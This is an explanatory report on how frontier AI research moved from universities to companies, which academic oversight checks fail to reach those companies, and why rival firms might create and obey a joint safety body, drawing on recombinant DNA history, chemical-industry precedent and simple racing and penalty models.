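# Industry self-regulation and oversight of frontier AI development

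## How companies came to lead frontier AI research

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Which models qualify changes as models improve, so researchers who need a fixed test usually base it on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. *Data on AI Models*, a database maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, defines a frontier model as one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The AI companies that train these models include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China.

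Self-regulation means that firms set rules for themselves and enforce them, singly or jointly. It comes in four degrees:

- A company's own policy. One firm decides which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. In AI the usual name for such a policy is a safety framework. The firm that wrote it can rewrite it.
- A joint code. Several firms sign the same promises, and each judges for itself whether it has kept them.
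- An industry body that inspects. Firms fund an organisation that sets standards and sends people to see whether members meet them. Its power over a member that fails may go no further than a bad report or expulsion.
- A self-regulatory organisation under a public agency. The body makes rules that bind its members and can discipline them, while a public authority can approve, overrule or replace what it does. FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers in the United States, works this way.

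People use the one word for all four, and often cite the record of one in support of another.

Companies now do most frontier AI research, and most checks on academic research do not bind them, so how to oversee AI companies has become a separate question.

### Counting models, people and papers

In 2025 companies produced 87 (91.6%) of the 95 AI models that Epoch AI judged notable, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). Universities produced one, companies and universities together produced five, and other organisations produced two. The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), put industry's share at nearly 90% for 2024 and 60% for 2023. In its slides on AI trends, the investment firm BOND (2025) divides the same series into an academic era from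 2003 to 2014 and an industry era since.

The count leans somewhat towards companies. Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it advances the state of the art, is heavily cited, has historical significance, has more than a million monthly users, or cost over $1 million to train, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*. Few university projects could meet either of the last two criteria. A model counts as a collaboration only when at least 30% of its authors come from each side, so a company team with one academic in five does not qualify. Academic work can also take years to gather the citations that make it notable, as BOND notes beside its chart. These biases may explain part of the rise from 60% to nearly 90% in a single year, and it would be unwise to read much into any one year's change. But they could not plausibly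 account for a gap of eighty-seven models to one.

Universities' share of large-scale machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023, according to a count by Besiroglu and colleagues cited in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

Three companies released 42 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, with 19 from OpenAI, 12 from Google and 11 from Alibaba. An industry oversight body could therefore cover much of the field with only a few members. But a body confined to American firms would miss close to half of the models, since Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 of the 95 and China with 30.

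The best-known account of the shift is a paper that Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published in *Science* in 2023. They looked first at the inputs to AI research, which *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, an announcement from MIT IDE, where Thompson and Ahmed worked, lists as computing power, large datasets and highly skilled researchers. They found that 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020, and that companies' hiring of AI professors had risen eightfold since 2006. They used model size as a stand-in for computing power and found that the average industry model for image classification in 2021 was 29 times bigger than the average academic one.

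They also found that industry's share of the ten biggest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author grew much more slowly, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Thompson told MIT Sloan that their research shows academics are being priced out.

Later data support the paper's findings on models but complicate its findings on hiring. Industry's share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada peaked at 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Companies hired about as many as before (280 in 2022, 288 in 2024), while universities nearly doubled their intake, from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI says this challenges the idea of an academic "brain drain", which seems fair for new graduates. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) still cites the 70% figure as evidence of a brain drain, although the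 share had already started to fall. However, the newer data cover only first jobs, so they don't show whether companies still hire established professors at the same rate.

Graduates shifted back towards university jobs in the same years that universities almost disappeared from the list of notable models. The comparison is rough because new staff take time to produce results, but it suggests that a shortage of trained people is not the main thing holding universities back.

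### Why companies pulled ahead

The growing need for compute is the most likely reason companies came to lead frontier AI research. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the amount of compute used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and that the total cost of training has grown 2.4 times a year. At that rate, the cost increases about eightyfold in five years, faster than research grants grow.

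Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers, which they defined as single-site systems of specialised chips with at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had cost about $200 million in today's money. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which has 200,000 chips and cost an estimated $7 billion. The most expensive government machines cost about $600 million each. From 2019 to March 2025, the private share of total performance in the data rose from under 40% to about 80%, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%.

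These shares come from data covering only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so a single large system could change them. They probably understate companies' share, because companies often don't publicise their machines as governments do. A more serious qualification is that the owner of the chips may not be the user, since a university can rent chips from a company. However, Pilz and colleagues point out that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, costs more than most academics can pay.

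A university that bought a cluster of 1,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that made up most of Colossus, would pay $35 million at Colossus's average price of $35,000 per chip ($7 billion for 200,000 chips). Colossus would be about 200 times as powerful. Companies normally use only part of a machine that size for one training run. Over the period that Pilz and colleagues studied, the largest industry systems had about ten times the performance that the largest runs required. A run that used a tenth of Colossus for 100 days, a typical length for a leading model, would occupy the university's entire cluster for 2,000 days, or five and a half years, at the same efficiency.

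Most researchers work with far fewer than 1,000 chips. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 on foundation models, the large models that others adapt to many uses. The accepted papers used a median of four graphics processors. That figure mixes academic and industry papers, and only about one paper in six disclosed a number. When Hao and colleagues asked authors, 46% of those whose papers they could compare had used more processors than the paper stated. But even a median ten times higher would be tiny beside a company's cluster. Part of the explanation is that few of these papers attempt what AI companies do. Only 13% dealt with pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data.

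Companies also have an advantage in data, which they gather as a by-product of serving customers. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson gave the example of WhatsApp, whose users sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020. Much of the text used to train language models comes from the open web, where universities can in principle collect it too. Companies have an advantage there partly because they are more willing to take legal risks. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes their advantage to "a cavalier attitude towards intellectual property that no serious university would allow". The wording is polemical, but universities do tend to be cautious about copyright. The ability to pay for data has since begun to matter as well. In May 2025 Amazon agreed to pay for a licence to train on the work of the *New York Times*, and Stanford HAI describes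 other AI developers turning to private sources as the stock of open data runs down.

There is some evidence that careful use of data can make up for a model's smaller size. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, built by the non-profit institute Ai2, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than xAI's Grok 4. Ai2 removed duplicates from the training text and selected for quality. Stanford HAI calls the results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks, which is generous given that Olmo 3 scored 78.1% and Grok 4 92.7% on a 2025 mathematics exam in the same report.

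There are fewer hard numbers on pay. Stanford HAI lists high salaries as one reason graduates go into industry, and research staff make up a substantial and growing share of the cost of developing a model. A university would struggle to match industry offers. But salary is hard to separate from compute as a motive, since someone who wants to train a very large model has to work somewhere with enough computing power, whatever the job pays.

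The last cause is revenue, which reinforces the other three. Pilz and colleagues describe a loop that followed when companies showed in the early 2020s, with products such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant, that large models had commercial uses. Investors put in more money, which paid for bigger computers, which produced better models, which attracted more users and then more investment. Research grants do not create such a loop, because a university that trains a good model does not usually earn enough from it to train the next one.

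OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that aimed to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it set up a capped-profit company to raise money for compute and staff.

Public budgets never came near this. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson noted that US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets one government's budget against global commercial spending. In a fairer comparison, they pointed out that Google's parent company had spent $1.5 billion on a single subsidiary, DeepMind, in 2019. Heavy commercial interest does not by itself drive public money out of a field. In pharmaceuticals, they noted, companies have provided about half of research funding in recent decades, and governments and non-profits the other half.

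### What universities still lead in

Universities produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 11.5% for industry, according to Stanford HAI's count of papers with a known affiliation. Universities also lead among the 100 most-cited papers of each year, where industry's number fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024.

That drop may overstate companies' decline in research, because the six exclude papers that companies wrote with universities. Google contributed to seven of the hundred papers for 2024, as many as Stanford University. Companies may also be publishing less of their research rather than falling behind. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) gives this explanation some support, as it found that papers with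 company authors used to draw about twice as many citations as papers without them.

Academia and industry also do different kinds of work. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) describes academic papers as leaning towards theory and new methods and industry papers towards application, with companies more inward-looking in their citations. A division of labour in which universities do the basic research and firms turn it into products would look sensible in most sciences, but Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* argues that a small number of companies have begun to erase it in AI. The obvious example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. It was both a basic advance and something the company could use.

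Academic work on foundation models now depends on companies more directly. Of the papers that Hao and colleagues collected, 4,851 came from universities and 1,425 from industry. The models that appeared most often in these papers were from the Llama family, which Meta built and released for download. Nearly half of the papers studied how finished models behave or how to run them well. A university can do excellent work of this kind with a few chips, but only while companies keep releasing models, which they are free to stop doing.

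Governments have tried to narrow the gap with public computing programmes. In the United States, a task force proposed a National AI Research Resource with a shared research cloud and public datasets, and the National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers time on government machines and on capacity that companies contribute. For a group that needs between a few chips and a few hundred, this access can determine whether a project happens. Universities produced one notable model in 2025, which suggests that the pilot has not brought them back to the frontier.

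Canada has run a national computing service for longer. Academic demand for its graphics processors grew 25-fold between 2013 and the early 2020s, and in the later years supply met only about a fifth of demand. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson wanted universities to keep enough capacity to audit companies' models, or to build alternatives where the public interest called for them. This is a more modest target than parity with companies, and a public programme could meet it without training the largest models.

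### Whether academia ever led large-scale AI

The account of universities leading frontier AI research and then losing that lead is roughly right for the years around 2012, but it doesn't fit the whole history. Researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, in 2012 and trained it on two graphics cards of a kind sold for video games.

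Companies did some of the important AI research long before 2015, when BOND's industry era begins. At IBM in the 1950s, Arthur Samuel wrote a draughts program that was one of the first programs to learn from experience. Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T's Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989, and AlexNet was a much larger network of the same type. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. DeepMind started as a private company in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson's figures for twenty AI benchmarks, companies, alone or with universities, had the leading model 62% of the time before 2017 and have had it 91% of the time since 2020.

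The computing data need a similar correction, because the fall in the public share of AI supercomputer performance since 2019 overstates what universities have lost in AI itself. Public bodies owned most of that performance in 2019, but Pilz and colleagues explain that machines such as Summit served many branches of science and were not built to train large AI models.

Universities can no longer take part in frontier research at full scale. When the leading experiment ran on two graphics cards, a professor could repeat it, improve on it or show that it was wrong. Carbon emissions from training, a crude measure of the change in scale, rose from about 0.01 tonnes for AlexNet, on Stanford HAI's estimate, to 72,816 tonnes for Grok 4 in 2025. IBM and Bell Labs worked alongside universities for decades on problems that academics could also afford to study. Today's AI companies sell the models they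 study, and hardly anyone outside the industry can afford to build models of the same size.

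## Which checks on academic research reach companies

Most academic research faces four checks: peer review and replication, ethics review boards, funders' conditions, and open publication. None of them binds a company that pays for its own research and does not need to publish it. Such a company faces one of these checks only when it wants something that requires it, such as a paper in a leading journal or a government grant.

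### Peer review and replication

Peer review begins when authors submit a paper to a journal or conference. Reviewers can demand changes or reject the paper, but they cannot stop the research, which is usually finished by then. Company researchers who submit to *Science* or to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, go through the same review as other researchers. But AI companies usually announce a new model in a report on their own websites, where no outside reviewer can delay it.

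Researchers can try to replicate a published result at any time, and a failed replication can discredit it. But no general rule obliges a company to make its work repeatable. Outsiders lack the money to retrain a frontier model, and for most of the notable models of 2025 they also lack the training code. They can still test whether a finished model behaves as the company says, but this can't confirm the company's account of how it trained the model.

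### Ethics review boards

In the United States, the main policy on research with human subjects is the Common Rule, which many federal agencies share. It relies on institutional review boards (IRBs), committees that must approve a study before it starts and can refuse, change or halt it. The rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, according to the Social Security Administration's *§ 431.101. To what does this policy apply?* A company that funds its own research therefore usually falls outside it. The main exceptions are makers of drugs, medical devices and biological products, according to *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014).

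Much AI research also has no human subjects as the rule defines them. A company that trains a model on public web pages, or tests whether the model can write malicious code, is usually not experimenting on anyone, so an IRB would have little to review even if the law covered the company. The lack of coverage matters more when a company experiments on its users, for example by making a chatbot more flattering to see whether people use it for longer.

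Facebook ran an experiment on its users' emotions for one week in January 2012. Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users Faces Blowback* recounts that the company altered people's news feeds without telling them, so that some saw fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Those who saw fewer negative posts then used slightly more positive words themselves. A Facebook researcher and two academic co-authors published the results in 2014 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

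The study passed every check without an IRB reviewing the experiment itself. The Common Rule did not apply because Facebook had used its own funds. Its academic collaborators were exempt from IRB review because they received only anonymised data, according to Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014). PNAS's policy was to follow the Common Rule, but Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, told *The Atlantic*, in remarks that Retraction Watch quoted, that the authors had reported approval from Cornell University's IRB on the basis of a "pre-existing dataset". Cornell's board had in fact decided that the project did not fall under its programme.

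Critics objected that users had agreed only to Facebook's terms of service and that no third party had properly reviewed the study's ethics, according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*. PNAS published an expression of concern but did not retract the paper.

Many universities apply the Common Rule to all their research with human subjects, whoever pays for it, but they can stop doing so. One critic of the Facebook study had assumed that Cornell applied the rule to all such research. He corrected this in The Laboratorium's *Three Letters About the Facebook Study* (2014), after learning that Cornell's latest agreement with the government covered only federally funded research.

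President Clinton, among others, wanted to extend the rule to private research. The prevailing view has been that this would be cumbersome and hard to enforce, and that most of the studies it covered would carry little risk. These are good reasons not to review every change to a web page, but weaker reasons not to review experiments designed to change how people feel.

### Funders' conditions and recombinant DNA

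An institution that accepts a grant must meet the funder's conditions, and the funder can withdraw the money if it doesn't. The history of recombinant DNA, a technique first reported in 1972 for moving genes from one species into the cells of another, shows how far this power extends.

In 1973 biologists at a scientific conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks. One fear was that a harmless bacterium could accidentally become infectious. The academy appointed a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford University. In a letter published in July 1974, the committee asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments until the dangers had been better assessed. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines.

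About 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and recommended that most recombinant DNA research go ahead under suitable containment. The new NIH committee first met the day after the conference, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that banned some experiments and set four levels of physical containment for the rest. The lowest level resembled an ordinary hospital laboratory, and at the highest scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The guidelines also required some experiments to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

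Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by then the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists". He gave this as one reason for issuing the guidelines before the agency had finished an environmental study.

The guidelines were not law, but the NIH could suspend or end its funding for a project that broke them, or for all such projects at the institution. A university that broke the guidelines using money from another source would therefore still put its NIH grants at risk. Review before an experiment began could also catch mistakes. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), described an application that failed to mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent neurotoxin. A committee member who knew the species pointed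 this out, and the committee turned the application down.

None of this bound companies that took no federal money. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to cover them, and Talbot counted 16 bills on recombinant DNA in Congress that year. None reached the floor of either house. Scientists lobbied against the bills, and supporters disagreed over whether a federal law should override stricter local rules. Some states and cities acted on their own. Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month pause in the higher-risk work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the question. The city then adopted the NIH guidelines with a few additions.

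Meanwhile, companies kept developing commercial uses. Work on human insulin, the first commercial health care product of recombinant DNA technology, started before federal guidelines for large-scale production existed, according to *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983). In May 1979 the NIH committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to support making the guidelines mandatory for institutions without NIH funding. The responsible cabinet secretary, Joseph Califano, instead chose a voluntary scheme, which the NIH added to the guidelines in January 1980.

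Under that scheme, a company could register its experiments with the NIH and have the agency confirm that its safety committee met the guidelines. Fifty-one companies had registered their committees by 1983. Companies also asked permission to grow cultures of more than ten litres, including those used to make insulin and growth hormone. In *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, Johnson (1982) reported that most of the industry had decided to comply.

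The Office of Technology Assessment found several weaknesses in the NIH's voluntary compliance scheme. The NIH committee had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981, though it had been reviewing large-scale applications since September 1979. Companies could withhold information as a trade secret, even when officials disagreed. Some committee members refused to attend the closed sessions that trade secrecy required. The NIH had few ways to monitor a company after approving its plans, and could not punish one that broke the rules. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the committee gave its approval without any authority behind it.

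There was no evidence that companies broke the guidelines, but the NIH did so little monitoring that it might have missed violations. Companies had good reasons to comply. A court would probably have used the guidelines to judge negligence after an accident, Congress might still have passed a law, and drug companies already took similar precautions to keep their products pure. The Office of Technology Assessment worried that companies entering the field later, which had not lived through the threat of legislation, would be more tempted to take shortcuts.

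The rules also became easier to follow. Further research suggested that scientists had overestimated the danger, and after a revision in November 1980 about 97% of permitted experiments needed no federal registration or review. The recombinant DNA case is reasonable evidence that companies will follow undemanding voluntary rules when they face the prospect of a law. It is much weaker evidence that an AI company would follow rules that required it to give up a lead over its rivals.

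### Open publication and what AI companies disclose

Journals and funders often require academics to share their methods and data, and academics need publications to build a career. Sharing lets other people find errors and hazards, although it does not stop an experiment. A company that does not need publications or grants can decide what to disclose.

The most systematic measure of those decisions is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each measuring whether a company has disclosed a particular piece of information. The indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. They gathered the information themselves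 for six companies that they scored without such a report, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Part of the fall may come from changes in the mix of companies and in the test, which used new indicators and set stricter standards for several of them. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, though among the top scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

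IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, which shows that a company can disclose far more than most do. But the three top scorers sell mainly to other businesses, and a company competing to build the most capable model may have more to lose by revealing its methods. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

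Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They were more willing to publish the results of capability and risk tests, but often without enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, even though a model trained on the answers can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

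### Hazards that academic review leaves out

One reply is that companies' freedom from academic review matters little, because that review was never designed for large-scale hazards. This is largely true of peer review and IRBs. Peer reviewers mainly judge whether findings are sound. IRBs protect the people in a study, and under the Common Rule they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Even an IRB with full authority over an AI company would have no clear grounds to object to a model that could help someone outside the study build a weapon.

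Academics have tried to widen the scope of review. In 2020 NeurIPS began to require a statement of each paper's broader impact, including possible harms. This requirement applied to company authors too, but only for the papers they submitted and only after they had done the work. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review comes earlier. Researchers who apply for certain university grants must explain what risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them, and they must satisfy a panel before they receive the money. This is again a funder's condition, so it cannot bind a company that funds its own research.

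The recombinant DNA guidelines are a partial exception to the reply, since the NIH wrote them to protect the public and enforced them through grants. But they covered only the physical risks of one technique, not its long-term effects on society.

AI companies can also cite their own internal reviews. Many have safety frameworks and staff who test models before release. Internal reviewers can see work the company never publishes and object while there is still time to act. Facebook appears to have reviewed its emotion study internally, though Fiske could say only that it had done so "in some unspecified way".

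University committees are internal too, but the NIH set the rules for those that reviewed biosafety. At least a fifth of a biosafety committee's members had to come from outside the institution, the public could read the minutes, and the NIH could cut off funds if the institution ignored a violation. A company decides for itself how independent its reviewers are and, unless a law requires disclosure, who learns what they found.

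Governments and outside evaluators have taken on some of this work. California requires developers of frontier models to report serious safety incidents to the state, and some companies let outsiders test a model before release. But US federal law does not generally require a company to get outside approval before it starts a frontier training run or experiments on a chatbot's users. Outsiders do not repeat frontier training runs to check the company's description of them, and they lack the information to check whether test questions were in the training data. AI companies also have no outside funder equivalent to the NIH, which set safety rules for universities and could cut off an institution's money for breaking them.

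## Why rival companies would agree to be policed

AI companies could set up their own overseer. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their model is FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. The three companies compete for the same customers and staff, and each would pay for an organisation that could slow it down. They could still benefit overall, because an accident at one company can damage the others. However, they could get much of this benefit without making the public any safer.

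### Expertise, speed and borders

Company staff know their own systems better than outsiders do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that AI regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and that a regulator who cannot judge a system's risks may be too strict or too lenient. All three worked at OpenAI, which stood to gain from the argument, but their point is hard to dispute because companies disclose so little about training. Their argument better supports giving an overseer access to companies than letting the industry own the overseer. A government can hire engineers from AI companies, and a law can make companies answer questions. Askell and colleagues add that a system's risks may be very hard to measure even for people who understand its technical details.

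Self-regulation can also be faster, because an industry body can rewrite a test as soon as its board agrees, while a legislature may take years to pass a statute. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that companies voluntarily submit models to a standards body up to 30 days before release, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The test would become compulsory for the American market only after it had proved effective, so the body could correct a bad test before then. But a public agency can also move quickly when it does not need a new statute for each change, as the NIH did when it revised its recombinant DNA guidelines. An industry body could also use its speed to loosen its rules.

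Companies also operate across borders that limit governments. Andrew King, a business scholar who studies self-regulation, told Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that "firms can regulate where nations cannot". Tuck's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* explains that nations have little control over distant firms and that no government institution exists for some cross-border problems. Askell and colleagues fear that strict rules in one country would lead AI companies to move, and countries to compete for them.

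This argument is weaker for AI than it seems. A company can apply one policy in every country where it operates, but that policy doesn't bind a rival that never joins. Hassabis wanted his standards to cover every frontier model, whatever its country of origin. TechCentral pointed out that he did not explain how a body anchored in the United States would compel Chinese developers to submit their models. Some leaders of Chinese AI companies also reject the approach. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, argues that security comes from broad access to the technology.

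### One company's accident as everyone's problem

A company has a direct reason to care about its rivals' safety if customers, investors and regulators cannot tell the companies apart. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, describe an industry's reputation as a commons because any one firm can spoil it for the rest. They cite research which found that General Motors lost more from a recall by Ford or Chrysler than the company making the recall did.

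Barnett and King tested the idea on the American chemical industry. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with a voluntary programme called Responsible Care. Barnett and King studied 92 accidents from 1980 to 2000 in which someone was hurt or killed, leaving out Bhopal. They followed the share prices of firms with chemical operations, 735 in all, for five days after each accident, and compared each price with the price they would expect from movements in the wider market.

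Before Bhopal, an accident at one firm lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3% on average. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the average loss was about 1.1%, and afterwards it was negligible. The firm that had the accident lost about 1.4% on average over the whole period. So in the late 1980s, an innocent firm could expect to lose almost as large a share of its value as the firm at fault, though the 1.1% and 1.4% figures cover different years.

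The first of these estimates is the least reliable, because only about 4% of the observations date from before Bhopal. The fall after 1989 is more convincing. Barnett and King tested whether it reflected fading memories of the disaster and found no support for that explanation. They also found that the improvement occurred for accidents at member firms, which is consistent with the programme having caused it. They think firms were more afraid of another very large accident than of losses of this size, and they do not claim that such losses persuaded firms to create the programme.

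Events in AI have followed a similar order. Hassabis published his plan about a month after the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5. TechCentral describes the shutdown as proof that Washington could switch off the most powerful models overnight. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. After the shutdown, even companies that had done nothing wrong could see how government action against one model might extend to theirs.

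A company can also benefit from a rival's trouble. *Banks' Reputation Commons* cites a study of American brewers, in which prohibition in one state led to more breweries in neighbouring states. The number of local breweries fell only when many neighbouring states banned alcohol, because the whole trade had lost legitimacy. A similar pattern seems likely in AI, where customers may switch to another company's model after a minor failure, but a disaster could bring restrictions on every company. Their shared reputation therefore gives companies more reason to cooperate on preventing disasters than on preventing everyday faults.

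Even where all firms benefit from self-regulation, each would prefer the others to do the work. Barnett and King found that Responsible Care protected the shares of non-members as well as members, so any firm could free-ride by benefiting from others' restraint without exercising its own. They could not fully explain why firms joined. Hassabis hopes that companies will want the prestige of having a model important enough to test. Unlike the protection from Responsible Care, that prestige would go only to members, but it would also attract companies that cared more about prestige than about the tests.

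### How racing discourages safety

Customers, courts and regulators ordinarily give companies reasons to make safe products, but Askell and colleagues argue that these incentives are weaker in AI. Customers cannot judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and little regulation aimed at AI existed when the paper was written. Competition makes the problem worse, because if one company gets ahead by spending less on safety, the others have a reason to cut back too. They may end up in the same positions in the race as before, but with riskier products.

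Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make selling unsafe drugs too expensive. They concede that being first may matter less in AI than their argument assumes, since later entrants can learn from the leader's work and mistakes.

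One model treats responsible AI development as a game between two companies, each of which either develops AI responsibly or cuts corners. Each company weighs the possible results of its choice by how likely its rival is to act responsibly. It is more likely to act responsibly itself if it trusts its rival, if both gain a lot from acting responsibly, if it loses little when its rival cuts corners, if it gains little by cutting corners, and if both would suffer badly from cutting corners. An inspector can increase trust and a penalty can make cutting corners less profitable, while the companies still compete on everything else.

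*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far such a race could go. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team randomly receives a capability level between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

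Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one race in n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If enmity among the five falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

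The model is useful for showing the direction of the effects: hostility always increases the danger in it, and extra competitors usually do. Its percentages are not forecasts, because it has a single finishing line and the teams cannot make binding agreements. AI companies release one system after another, and Askell and colleagues point out that cooperation is generally easier when the same players meet repeatedly, since a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. They add that very rapid progress could make the race more like a single round.

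In the example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% when the two teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts back on safety to stay ahead. An industry body would learn a great deal about how capable its members' models were, and sharing this with other members could intensify the race. Sharing news that members were following the safety rules should have the opposite effect, because it would give each company more reason to trust the others.

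### When a company would comply

A simple calculation shows how large a penalty a joint body would need. Suppose a safety measure costs a company c and cuts the chance of an accident by q. An accident costs the industry L, which n companies share equally. The company's own gain from the measure is qL/n, so it acts alone only if

qL/n > c.

Now suppose the companies create a body that detects a breach with probability p and imposes a penalty F. A company that skips the measure faces an expected penalty of pF. It complies if

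qL/n + pF > c.

In a hypothetical example, an accident would cost five companies $10 billion in total, and each company could cut its probability by five percentage points by spending $200 million on a measure. The industry gains 0.05 × $10 billion, or $500 million, from each company that takes the measure. But the company that pays receives only a fifth of this, $100 million, so none acts alone. If each company's measure removes a separate five points of risk, the results for any one company, compared with nobody acting, are as follows.

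| | The other four take the measure | The other four skip it |
|---|---|---|
| The company takes it | gains $300m | loses $100m |
| The company skips it | gains $400m | no change |

All five companies are $300 million better off if everyone takes the measure than if nobody does. Yet each does $100 million better by skipping it, whatever the others do. Trust alone cannot solve this version of the problem, because a company certain that its rivals would take the measure would still gain by skipping it.

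The expected penalty has to exceed the $100 million a company would gain by breaking the rules. If the body catches one breach in four, the penalty F must exceed $400 million. If it catches one in twenty, F must exceed $2 billion. A company might resign from a voluntary body rather than pay that much. If the other four kept following the rules, it would get $400 million outside the body and $300 million inside, so membership would need to bring it a separate benefit worth more than $100 million.

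A fast rival outside the body makes compliance even harder. Suppose the safety measure delays each release, and the outsider takes $150 million of business from the company in the meantime. The measure then costs the company $350 million in total. This now exceeds the company's own gain by $250 million, so at the same rate of detection the penalty must exceed $1 billion. Each member would still gain $150 million if they all acted together. But if the outsider pushed the cost above $500 million, the measure would no longer be worth it even to the industry, and members would have good reason to vote it down. The body's rules could then be too weak even if every member obeyed them.

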